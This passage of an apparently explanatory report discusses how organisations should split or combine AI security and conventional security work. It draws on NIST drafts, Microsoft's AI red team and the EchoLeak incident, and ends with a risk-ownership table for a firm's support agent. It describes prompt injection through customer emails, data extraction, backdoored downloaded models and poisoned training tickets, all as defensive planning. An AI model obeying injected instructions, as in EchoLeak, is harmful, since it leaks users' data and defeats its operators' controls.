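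Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) give good arguments for a separate layer in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST draft. They say that AI vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and harder to predict, verify, diagnose and document than those of other systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them hard to mitigate.

David C adds that many security professionals with web experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. A tester who closes a report after ten failed tries, or a developer who thinks a list of forbidden phrases has fixed the problem, is applying habits that are sound in web security but don't suit prompt injection. The assets are also different, and few application security teams know how to check training data or weights for a backdoor.

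Microsoft has partly separated its AI security testing from its other security testing. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, grew out of the company's existing red teams and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. But Microsoft's experience also supports integrating AI security with application and network security.

In one operation, Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application with a generative model used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, with a flaw that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product's developers updated the library and moved it to an isolated environment, and neither fix involved the model. In another case, outside researchers could infer the contents of encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Copilot because the traffic revealed the length of each token. The remedy was to change how the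 services sent their data. Microsoft's testers conclude that a team that attacks only the model may find weaknesses that don't matter in the finished product and will miss serious ones in the surrounding system.

NIST most clearly favours integration. Megas and colleagues assume that organisations already have a security programme and want them to add AI to it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* calls the security of AI systems "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, say the necessary controls "will largely be similar" to those for any software.

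NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with Vassilev as first author, treats those attacks as a distinct field. The two positions are compatible because new kinds of attack may still require existing kinds of control. An overlay is a set of security controls selected from NIST's general catalogue and adapted to one kind of system.

Pillitteri and Vassilev's example shows the limits of this approach. The controls they list against model poisoning include least privilege, change control, system monitoring, malicious code protection, integrity checks and supply chain controls. These would make it harder to alter the appliance firm's model on its own server, and they would limit what a poisoned model could do, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the download. Pillitteri and Vassilev want organisations to compare their existing controls with each risk and look for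 gaps. Here, the existing controls don't cover what the model has learned, and a backdoor scanner can cover only part of it.

NIST hasn't finished either document. Its *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists the framework profile as "Reviewing Comments", nearly a year after the December 2025 draft. Participants at a January 2026 workshop discussed the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

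NIST renamed its overlay project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses, including single agents and groups of agents, but the newest draft on the project's page is still an outline from January 2026 for predictive models, which doesn't cover a support agent.

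Separate teams can also leave gaps between them. EchoLeak needed both a model that followed instructions in an email and a web service that forwarded data. A specialist in prompt injection might have considered the forwarding service someone else's problem, while a web tester might have judged it harmless because only Microsoft's own software used it. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs that the people handling the later incident didn't understand. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to a division between AI and security staff, but the case shows the risk of keeping knowledge about agents in one group.

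A single team that handles all security work may still have nobody who knows how to test a model. The evidence for and against combining the work comes from a few incidents and the experience of particular organisations, not from a comparison of firms that divided it differently. Whatever the arrangement, each risk needs someone with the authority to change the system, because a test team that finds a weakness often can't fix it.

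### Responsibilities at the appliance firm

In the table below, the owner decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and makes sure that the check and the control are in place. Other people may do the work. In a small firm, one person might hold several of these roles.

| Risk | AI-specific check | Conventional control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email wins an improper refund | Simulate hostile emails before each release | Refund limits in the order server, with a person's approval above them | Head of customer service |
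| The agent sends one customer's data to another | Plant invented customer records and try to extract them | Access only to the sender's own orders, and fixed recipients for outgoing mail | Lead developer |
| The downloaded model contains a backdoor | Run a backdoor scan, knowing that it may miss some | The same limits on refunds and mail | Security manager |
| Someone plants false support tickets in the training data | Review tickets with unusual refunds before fine-tuning | Restricted access to the ticket store, with a record of changes | Help desk manager |
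| Someone replaces the model file | Verify the maker's signature and sign the firm's own version | Restricted write access to the model server | IT operations manager |
| The software that runs the model has a flaw | Find every copy, including those on laptops | Dependency scans, updates, a login and no open internet port | IT operations manager |
| The second model's maker replaces it without notice | Repeat the fingerprint test and the attack simulation | A contract that requires notice of changes, and as little customer data as possible in each request | Supplier manager |
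| The outside developer's mail server changes | Compare tool descriptions with the approved text | A pinned version and access to the support mailbox only | Lead developer |
| Staff connect agents that nobody has approved | Search laptops and permission records | An administrator's approval for each new connection | Security manager |
| A test affects real customers | Use invented customers and reset the agent after each try | A separate network with no route to live mail or payments | Head of testing |
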